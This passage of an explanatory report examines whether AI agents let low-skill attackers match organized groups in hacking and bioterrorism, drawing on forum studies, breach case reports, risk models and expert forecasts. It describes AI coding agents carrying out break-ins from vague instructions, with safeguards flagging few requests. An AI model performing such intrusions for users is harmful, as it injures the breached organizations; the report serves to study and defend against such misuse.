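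Sellers also advertised chatbots without safety restrictions, supposedly designed for crime. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used these products successfully to learn or to build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Many newcomers join the forums as much for the company and the identity of being a hacker as for the knowledge, and they dislike getting replies from a machine, so even a chatbot that explained everything perfectly would be a poor substitute for other members.

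### Rented crime had already lowered the need for skill

Beginners found it easier to use what other people had made than to learn to hack with AI. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. As the communities grew, newcomers began using tools they didn't understand, and sellers found they could charge for helping customers set them up. It then became more profitable for sellers to run the tools themselves and sell the result. Criminologists call this cybercrime-as-a-service. Customers can rent a network of hijacked computers or pay someone to knock a website offline, and some groups specialize in getting the first access to a victim's system.

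This changes the baseline for measuring how much AI helps. Suppose, as an invented example, that a beginner succeeds at some crime 2% of the time working alone, 30% of the time when paying for a service, and 35% of the time with AI. AI adds 33 percentage points compared with working alone but only 5 compared with paying for the service. It would still matter to people who can't afford the service or don't trust the seller, and to those who want to attack something no service covers.

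Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill is now a small part of most cybercrime. The harder work is dealing with customers, collecting money and avoiding the police, and a program that writes code doesn't help much with those tasks. Before 2026, AI had helped more in businesses that depend on large amounts of text and images, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even there, people complained that everyone was doing the same thing and that returns were falling.

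The study's title refers to two possible futures. In a "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can run AI agents that do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", people use AI to write code and handle routine tasks, but the business of crime stays much the same. The evidence up to the end of 2025 was closer to vibercrime.

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to July 10, 2026, and closely read another 575 discussions. From January, forum members used AI, especially Claude, to write code on a large scale. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and many people finished projects but couldn't make money from them. Discussions of agents were mostly about routine administration and fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues concluded that only people who already had skills were using AI coding effectively, and that there was still no evidence of major disruption to the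 hacking side of cybercrime.

### Three attacks that needed little from the attacker

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. According to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker was probably a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill who wanted money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. Amazon's investigators would normally have taken this much custom software as a sign of a well-funded development team.

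AI helped this attacker reach many targets but not difficult ones. The firewalls' owners had neglected basic security. There were fewer victims than firewalls, because some organizations apparently owned several. The attacker then broke into several organizations' internal networks and tried to reach their backups, which attackers sometimes do before demanding a ransom. But the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against up-to-date systems. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan and could not work out why an attempt had failed. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

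The attacker in the second case did even less of the work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, covering breaches of at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions, and the agent worked out how to get in and what to take. The agents flagged his requests as violations only ten times, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got some suggestions, but the sessions don't show that he made any money.

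His inexperience was more obvious in how he exposed himself. He had put the agents on someone else's server, and the owner discovered the intrusion, copied all his files and gave them to OALABS. He had also asked an agent to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name. The agents made up for much of his lack of technical skill, but they didn't keep him from making these careless mistakes, which an experienced criminal would probably have avoided.

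In October 2026, a researcher at the security company NorForge reported a campaign that needed even less human effort. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, says the researcher found about two dozen malicious installations of Cairn, a free platform for running AI agents, that their users had accidentally left visible online. The most active user wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents then tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping websites and got into sites belonging to over 100 companies.

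The success rate was about 8%. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours of work. The researcher estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI, or about $50 per success, including the cost of the failures. Reuters checked the hacker's records itself to identify victims, and several companies acknowledged an incident, so the break-ins are better documented than most. But Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken, and one company said the affected site held only product support information.

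The researcher, who had worked in security for almost three decades, was impressed by how the agents had solved some problems and called their work "not script kiddie stuff". But nobody knows how skilled the agents' user was. The short instructions included preferred tactics, so an expert might have written them. The campaign is strong evidence that one person can now attack many sites with very little effort, but weaker evidence that the person needs no skill.

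Other attackers also used the platform this way. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three who used it to steal money or keep access to victims' systems. In November, Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn had gained access to, or data from, 10 of at least 19 organizations they targeted. That success rate is much higher than 8%, but these attackers may have picked easier targets or studied them more carefully first.

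### States and established criminals

Capable groups began handing work to agents earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion operation in which an attacker let Claude Code help decide how to get into networks and which data to take. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

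Critics took the low success rate as a sign that AI had not made the group much more effective. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic headlines. But these targets were presumably much harder to breach than neglected firewalls, so a few successes could be worth more to a spy agency than hundreds of easy ones. Nobody knows how many of these targets the group would have breached without AI.

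*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this campaign with other misuse of Anthropic's models. It gives a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The Chinese campaign scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range of methods. The campaign stood out because the group had built software that let the AI carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. People still set the direction and controlled the final extraction of data.

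The share of the 832 accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

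These figures seem to support the leveling view, but they don't measure uplift. The score combines the user's apparent intentions, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible damage. There is no comparison with what the same people could have done without AI. Claude also judged each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, which is difficult when an AI is doing much of the work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise in risk may come from better detection.

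The choice of accounts could also hide some of the effect of skill. The analysis included only banned accounts with enough detail about their activities, which probably left out more of the unskilled people whose harmful attempts failed early than of those who made progress. If so, the unskilled users in the sample were more successful than unskilled users in general, and the sample understates the gap between them and skilled users.

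In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos studied records of AI use that attackers had accidentally exposed and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Unskilled people made tools that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Skilled people built highly effective systems for breaking into networks or found series of unknown flaws that they could sell or report.

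In one of their examples, the operator knew a lot about sending bulk email but not much about programming. The operator told an AI what the system should do and left it to build almost everything. The result was far beyond what the operator could have programmed, but it kept breaking, and a substantial share of the AI's work went into repairing problems caused by its own earlier changes. The operator had enough experience with email to notice when the delivery figures were implausible, whereas a complete beginner might have believed them. Supporters of the amplifying view worry about this sort of partly skilled person.

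Anthropic and Talos may disagree partly because they measured different things. Anthropic assessed how risky an account's activity was, while Talos judged the quality of what people had made. A beginner and an expert who both use an agent inside a victim's network can get similar risk scores, even if only the expert can deal with an unusual obstacle. Talos gives examples instead of rates, so its conclusion also depends on which cases its researchers chose.

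Anthropic's next report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers more than ability does. Its hacking cases include:

- A Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents handled much of the work, including keeping its tools usable as defenders responded.
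- A Chinese-speaking team that targeted about 50 organizations and ran a research program that found previously unknown flaws in security products. Two of its members were undergraduates.
- Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal collective. After one of them broke into a software provider, agents did nearly all the work of taking data from about 200 of its customers.
- A politically motivated hacker who worked alone against European parties, media and related organizations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

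The lone hacker is Anthropic's best example of AI closing the gap between individuals and groups. One person broke into the targets, processed the stolen data and built a search engine for personal information with tens of millions of records, which would once have taken several people. But Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand, and it describes someone who built specialized tools and knew how to use them. The case is therefore stronger evidence that AI can replace colleagues than that it can replace training. A skilled person working alone may have gained more from AI than an unskilled one would have.

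### How the two kinds of attacker compare

The table sets the cases with low-skill or apparently solitary attackers beside those of organized groups.

| Case | Attacker | Targets and result | What people did | How it was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, early 2026 | One person or a small group, low to medium skill | Over 600 poorly secured devices | Directed AI throughout, with trouble adapting | Attacker left files on a public server |
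| OALABS case | One person, low skill | At least 14 companies | Gave vague instructions | Owner of a hijacked server found the files |
| Shopping sites, autumn 2026 | Apparently one person, skill unknown | Over 100 companies, from more than 1,200 sites tried | Wrote a few lines | User left the agent platform visible online |
| Political hacker, spring 2026 | One person, skill unclear | At least 14 of 42 | Directed agents and built tools with AI | Anthropic's investigation |
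| Chinese state-linked group, 2025 | Organized and skilled | A small number of about 30 | Set direction and controlled the removal of data | Anthropic's investigation |
| Russian espionage, 2025–2026 | State-linked and skilled | More than 20 organizations targeted, several breached | Adjusted the automated work when needed | Anthropic's investigation |

The less skilled attackers reached many targets but depended on finding weak ones. The state-linked groups went after fewer organizations because they wanted particular information. An attacker who doesn't care which company is hit can move on to an easier target after a failure, but a spy who needs one ministry's email can't. The success rates in the table are therefore a poor measure of who was better at hacking.

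Cheap AI agents also make more targets worth attacking. Shao (2026) points out in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that skilled hackers used to concentrate on valuable victims because each attack took so much effort. If a break-in costs $50 in AI use, data worth a few hundred dollars may be enough to justify it. This puts small organizations at greater risk, even from attackers who can't break into well-defended ones.

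People in both sets of cases left much of the technical work to AI agents. The OALABS attacker gave vague orders and accepted the results, while the state-linked groups designed systems around the AI, decided what information mattered and changed the automated work when it needed improving. Anthropic says that people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. It also says that some of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step, so an attack that runs by itself isn't necessarily more harmful.

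Agents may be changing which attackers persist. The firewall attacker gave up when a network was difficult, but by the autumn, agents were spending most of a day on a single website without anyone urging them on. A beginner can now get that persistence for the price of the computing. It still differs from a campaign in which a team returns to a target for months, remembers what it learned and prepares new tools in the meantime. Organized groups are automating persistence too. The Chinese-speaking team in Anthropic's report had agents that kept records between sessions and continued research while their owners were away.

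All three attackers in the low-skill set exposed their own files or systems. Capable attackers also made mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters member revealed parts of his own infrastructure, and the state-linked groups relied on a commercial AI service whose owner could monitor them. Using someone else's AI is a weakness for any attacker, but a group with technical staff can more easily run its own model or switch providers.

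### Which attackers become visible

The low-skill cases were discovered because the attackers were careless, which makes them a poor sample of everyone who uses AI to attack. If researchers discovered 5% of 1,000 careless beginners and 1% of 100 careful professionals, they would find 50 beginners and one professional. Anyone who counted only the published cases would think beginners were 50 times as common as professionals, when they were ten times as common.

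A second gap in the evidence makes beginners look more capable than they are. News stories are unlikely to cover someone who gives an agent a few instructions, fails to break into anything and loses interest. The OALABS attacker breached at least 14 companies, but nobody knows whether he was typical or whether hundreds of similar people had tried and failed. His case therefore shows what a low-skill attacker can do with AI, but not how likely one is to succeed.

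AI companies see a different part of the problem. Anthropic can study conversations with its own models, but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. It describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, but Talos studied records that closed-model products leave behind, so it was more likely to find people who used them.

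The publishers also have something to gain. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, because they sell protection. Anthropic's reports advertise the power of its models and its close monitoring for misuse, though they also reveal that its safeguards failed. These incentives are a reason to be careful with broad claims, such as that AI has given everyone the abilities of a state. They are a weaker reason to doubt that particular break-ins happened, especially where victims have confirmed them.

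Forum posts have the opposite bias, because people who have found a profitable method may keep it to themselves, while those who are stuck ask for help. The study covered forums that anyone can join, so its data left out private groups and more professional gangs. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that real success would have left traces. In the past, when a new method worked, people soon began selling tools, guides and services based on it.

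### Conflict or change

The forum study covered thousands of discussions and found that most newcomers get little from AI. That finding can be correct even if a few low-skill attackers are using AI to break into companies. The disagreement is about whether those few are exceptions or early examples of what will become common.

The dates explain some of the difference. The main forum data end in December 2025, a month before the firewall attacks began, and the additional data end more than two months before the shopping-site campaign started. But the additional data cover the period of the firewall attacks, and Hughes and colleagues still found then that AI worked mainly for skilled people, so the forum study isn't simply out of date.

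The kind of AI probably matters more. Forum members mostly discussed chatbots and coding assistants, while the OALABS attacker and the shopping-site hacker left the work to agents. RAND likewise found small gains from chatbots and complete success when an agent did the work. This agreement makes a real change in 2026 more plausible than either set of evidence would alone.

Agents could also make the forums a worse place to look for that change, because a beginner who can ask an agent to do the job has less reason to ask other people how to do it. The market that Hughes and colleagues expected might not appear either, because Cairn is free to download and the AI companies themselves sell the agents. But a person who breaks into a company still needs a way to profit from it, which should bring at least some newcomers to the forums.

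The sources also measured success differently. The forum study examined whether AI had changed cybercrime as a business, while the reports on particular attacks counted break-ins. The firewall attacker may have been preparing a ransom demand, but Amazon did not report one. There is no evidence that the OALABS attacker earned anything, and the amount of data stolen from the shopping sites is unknown. By contrast, Claims Journal mentions an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

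Agents have probably reduced the skill needed to break into poorly defended systems, and the change became visible during 2026. There is much less evidence that beginners can now break into well-defended systems or make a living from what they steal. Repeating the forum study with data from after July 2026 could help show how far the change has spread. If many beginners were succeeding, more newcomers should be offering stolen data or access to companies, and the price of that access should be falling.

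## What a group supplies besides skill, and whether numbers replace it

An agent can do the technical work of a break-in, but the attacker still has to pay for it and find a use for what it steals. Groups have resources besides skill that help with these problems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes. Only two are kinds of skill, namely ability with AI and knowledge of the subject. The other four are organization, facilities, money and time. An attacker can have some of these six without the others. For example, a small cell of extremists might have little money and no laboratory but know the subject well and be willing to spend months on a plot.

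Zhang's lowest level of organization is one to four people who do everything themselves. The highest is an institution of 100 or more people that keeps what it has learned when members leave. Zhang cites research that links a terrorist organization's size and connections to how deadly it is. But successful groups also attract recruits, so size may not be the cause.

### What agents can replace

| What a group supplies | Attack by computer | Physical attack |
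|---|---|---|
| Money | Agents make many attacks cheap | Someone still has to pay for premises and equipment |
| Materials | Mostly software, some of it free | AI can give advice about materials but can't provide them |
| Division of labor | Several agents can work at once | AI can help plan the work, but people or machines have to do it |
| Persistence | An agent can work for hours unattended | People have to keep going for weeks or months |
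| Trust | The attacker needs fewer accomplices | The attacker needs fewer advisers, but still needs people with access or practical skills |

The agent attacks on shopping websites cost far less than the September 11 plot or past weapons programs. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) puts their cost at $4.17 for each site tried. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives inflation-adjusted estimates of about $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs and $900,000 for al-Qaeda's September 11 plot. Iraq spent around $10 billion on nuclear weapons under Saddam Hussein and still failed to build one, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. AI advice might prevent some expensive mistakes, but an individual would still need enough money for a first attempt.

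Access to a laboratory may be scarcer than money. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, plus more in companies. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, put the number at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one step is and whether anyone would notice the work. Montague assumed that only one person in 100 has long-term, unsupervised access to a laboratory. If that is right, most people would have nowhere to use the skills even if AI taught them to everyone.

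AI seems best able to replace division of labor when all the work is on a computer. The political hacker in Anthropic's report did what would once have taken several people. In a physical attack, AI might help separate cells coordinate, even if it can't do their work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers three possible results: more attempts, better timing, and greater harm because the cells combine different abilities. That would make decentralized actors more like an organized group. But in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make the reasonable but untested prediction that existing groups will be better at turning information into action, because they can pool skills and equipment.

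AI agents can already keep working at a task on a computer, but a laboratory project also needs someone to replace a broken machine or start again after a contaminated experiment. A group can keep a project going when one member is arrested or gives up, but a lone attacker's project ends if they give up, however good the AI's advice.

AI agents reduce the number of people an attacker has to trust, but they don't remove the need for trust. Someone who steals data with an agent may still need a buyer, and buyers prefer sellers with a reputation.

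### The cost of having members

Each additional member might be arrested, talk to a friend or have second thoughts. Suppose each member has an independent 3% chance per year of exposing the plot. The chance of staying hidden for a year is then 97% for one person, 86% for a group of 5, 54% for a group of 20 and 5% for a group of 100.

Unlike the groups in this calculation, real groups can limit the damage by telling each member very little. Being large doesn't guarantee detection, either. Aum had thousands of members, and the police mostly left it alone for years. Still, small operations are probably harder to notice, as Righetti points out about illegal laboratories.

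AI could therefore help a group stay hidden by reducing the number of people it needs, even if the group's work doesn't improve. If agents allowed 5 people to do the work of 20, the group's chance of staying hidden for a year would rise from 54% to 86%. Someone who already works alone can't benefit this way. The benefit is most likely in hacking, where agents already do much of the work members used to do.

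### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The main advantage individuals have over groups is that there are so many of them. Sandberg and Nelson examined whether this outweighs their weakness in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), using a "risk chain" that runs from the intention to attack to a biological event. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected successes = *N* × *a* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

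Here, *N* is the number of people or groups, *a* is the chance that each one tries, and each *p* is the chance of passing one of the *k* steps.

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But weaker actors' disadvantage multiplies with every step, so they can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

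An invented example with four steps shows how AI might change this. Without AI, a novice has a 10% chance of passing each step, and a group has a 50% chance. If AI helps with a step, the novice's chance of passing it rises to 50% and the group's to 90%.

| Steps AI helps with | Novice succeeds | Group succeeds | Novice attempts equal to one group attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 6.25% | 625 |
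| One | 0.05% | 11.25% | 225 |
| Two | 0.25% | 20.25% | 81 |
| Three | 1.25% | 36.45% | 29 |
| Four | 6.25% | 65.61% | About 10 |

When AI helps with one step, the novice's chance of success rises fivefold and the group's rises 1.8-fold, but the group gains 5 percentage points and the novice only 0.04 points. Whether novices or groups become the bigger source of successful attacks depends on how many of each there are. If novices make 400 attempts for every attempt by a group, the expected number of successes without AI is 0.04 for the novices and 0.0625 for the group. With AI, the novices' figure rises to 0.2 and the group's to 0.1125, so the novices overtake the group even though each novice remains very unlikely to succeed.

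Attacks on poorly protected computers are probably near the bottom of the table, because an agent can help with nearly every step, while physical attacks are probably nearer the top. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that even a very large improvement in the information-dependent stages may add little to the overall chance of success as long as the physical stages remain very hard. In the example, if AI made three steps certain but did nothing for the fourth, the novice's chance of success would be at most 10% and the group's at most 50%. Automated laboratories might eventually let AI help with some of the physical steps.

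Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the number of attackers hardly matters because one step is so hard that only a well-funded program could attempt it. Nobody can calculate from a new organism's design how it would spread in the real world, he says, and finding out would be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He adds that a program that could do this would be large enough for intelligence agencies to find. He presents his argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, although their model also usually points to powerful actors. His estimate comes from reasoning, not measurement, and his argument covers only new organisms capable of global catastrophe. It gives little reassurance about a smaller attack with a known organism.

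In hacking, AI can also change how many attacks each person attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the number of capable attackers from the number of attempts each makes per year, and AI could raise both. Sanabria illustrates how scarce attackers used to be with the two criminals behind the 2016 Uber breach, who had more than 100,000 working login credentials but had time to use only one other set before their arrest. AI agents could have tried many more. A lone hacker with agents can therefore make up for a low success rate by making more attempts, which someone planning a physical attack usually can't do.

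### Linked steps and unequal harm

The example assumes that all novices are equally able. Suppose instead that 1% of them are as capable as the group, with a 50% chance of passing each step, while the rest still have a 10% chance. The average novice's chance of passing the first step barely changes, from 10% to 10.4%. But the average chance of completing all four steps rises about sevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.07%, because the same few people tend to pass every step.

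As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains, multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the exact chance of completing the whole sequence only if each rate is measured among those who passed the earlier steps. In this example, those rates are about 10%, 12%, 18% and 32%. They rise because most of the weaker novices drop out early. A researcher who tested a fresh set of novices on each step would miss this rise and underestimate how many could complete the sequence.

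This variation among novices also reduces the effect of AI. If AI helps with one step as before, the novices' overall success rate rises only about 2.2-fold instead of fivefold, because most of the successes already came from the more capable novices. One group attempt is then worth 69 novice attempts, down from 86. Linked steps therefore make novices as a whole more dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, but AI does less to narrow the gap between them and groups. Partial success can also link steps. A hacker who completes one step clumsily may leave evidence that makes the next one harder, and a model that records only success or failure omits this effect.

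Counting successes also treats every attack as equally harmful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and by severity. With 400 novice attempts for each group attempt and AI helping with one step, the novices had 0.2 expected successes and the group had 0.1125. If a successful group attack kills ten times as many people as a successful novice attack, the group's expected death toll is more than five times the novices'.

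Severity could easily vary by more than that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that a chemical or biological attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If so, the larger attacks account for about three times as many expected deaths as those a tenth their size, and a few rare disasters account for most of the total. If only groups can cause such disasters, groups matter more than their share of successful attacks suggests. But an individual could also cause one with something that spreads by itself, because the harm would no longer depend on the attacker's resources.

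### What forecasters expect

Righetti has estimated the risk from "lone wolf" attackers, defined as one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organization or state. In this model, the chance that any such attackers cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths is 0.15% per year without further help from AI. Righetti then assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science and technical subjects to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, the annual chance rises to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

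The increase comes mostly from the number of graduates. Without AI, people with doctorates in laboratory biology make about half of the expected attempts by people with the necessary laboratory skill, ignoring the chance that someone stops them. With AI, they make about a tenth, and people with bachelor's degrees make about 70%, partly because Righetti assumes that AI makes people with bachelor's degrees twice as likely to try. The model shows how numbers could outweigh training, but it leaves out larger groups, so it can't be used to compare numbers with organization.

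The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they had seen them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares some of the median forecasts with the proportion of beginners who completed the three core tasks.

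| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, which fits the idea that experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

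Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked what a more worrying trial would imply. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median chance of an outbreak would be 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift corresponded to roughly double the risk. If half of the beginners succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

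It makes sense for the risk to rise less than the beginners' success rate. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether an amateur can make a virus. Experts and states could also cause an outbreak, and they would not become five times as capable just because beginners did. If a third of the original risk came from people like the trial's participants, and only that third rose fivefold, the total would go from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and their answers are judgments about an event too rare to check them against. They may also have taken a successful trial as a sign that AI would help trained people more.

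For a repeat of the trial, the forecasters expected success rates with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These estimates may be too low. Forecasters have expected progress in the laboratory too early, but they have underestimated progress on written tests. In an earlier survey by the institute, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

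### How safeguards affect individuals and groups

Refusals are most effective against people who depend on a company's chatbot. On Zhang's scale of technical ability, people at the lowest level can use only existing AI products, while those at the next level can run a model themselves. A group is more likely to have at least one member who can run a model. It may also have specialists who can do some steps without the model's help, whereas a novice who gets a refusal may have nobody else to ask.

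Account bans also set a novice back more than a group, at least at first. If the agent supplied most of the skill, losing it could end the novice's attempt, whereas a group keeps its people and what they have learned. But a company that bans an account may also tell the police, and one member's conversations could then expose the rest of the group, so monitoring makes having members riskier.

Releasing a model's weights removes refusals, bans and monitoring by the developer, who can't recall the model afterward. Novices benefit mainly by getting help that a company would refuse. A group with technical staff can also adapt the model to its own work. Novices will gain more as these models become easier to run. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they described possible attackers inconsistently or not at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek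 and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

Controls on the supply of dangerous materials work differently because they apply no matter which AI model an attacker used. They are irrelevant to most hacking, but in physical attacks they probably most hinder people with no institution behind them. In the four-step example with AI helping at one step, suppose a supply control cuts the novice's chance at another step from 10% to 1% and the group's from 50% to 40%. The novice's overall chance falls by 90% and the group's by 20%, so one group attempt is now worth 1,800 novice attempts instead of 225. The control makes everyone less dangerous, but a larger share of the remaining danger comes from groups. Insiders are a separate problem because their jobs may already give them access to materials, and Chan and colleagues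 warn that safeguards on AI models are less effective against them.

Experts expect a combination of controls to work well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if companies also kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. But the survey did not separate individuals from groups, so these measures might do much less against a well-funded program.

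In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined". They want separate tests for chemical weapons and for biological agents that don't spread from person to person, since these require different technical steps. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni is skeptical, challenges people who warn of such attacks to name a terrorist group that is trying to make these weapons, and thinks a disturbed loner would simply buy a rifle.

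Olvera's practitioners also say that bombs, guns and cyberattacks suit almost any attacker's purpose better than biological weapons do. AI makes some of those easier too, so it may not give anyone a reason to switch to biology. This strongly suggests that attempts at biological attacks will remain rare, among groups as well as individuals. The argument is weaker for the few attackers who want mass death for its own sake, as Aum did, and it doesn't apply to hacking.
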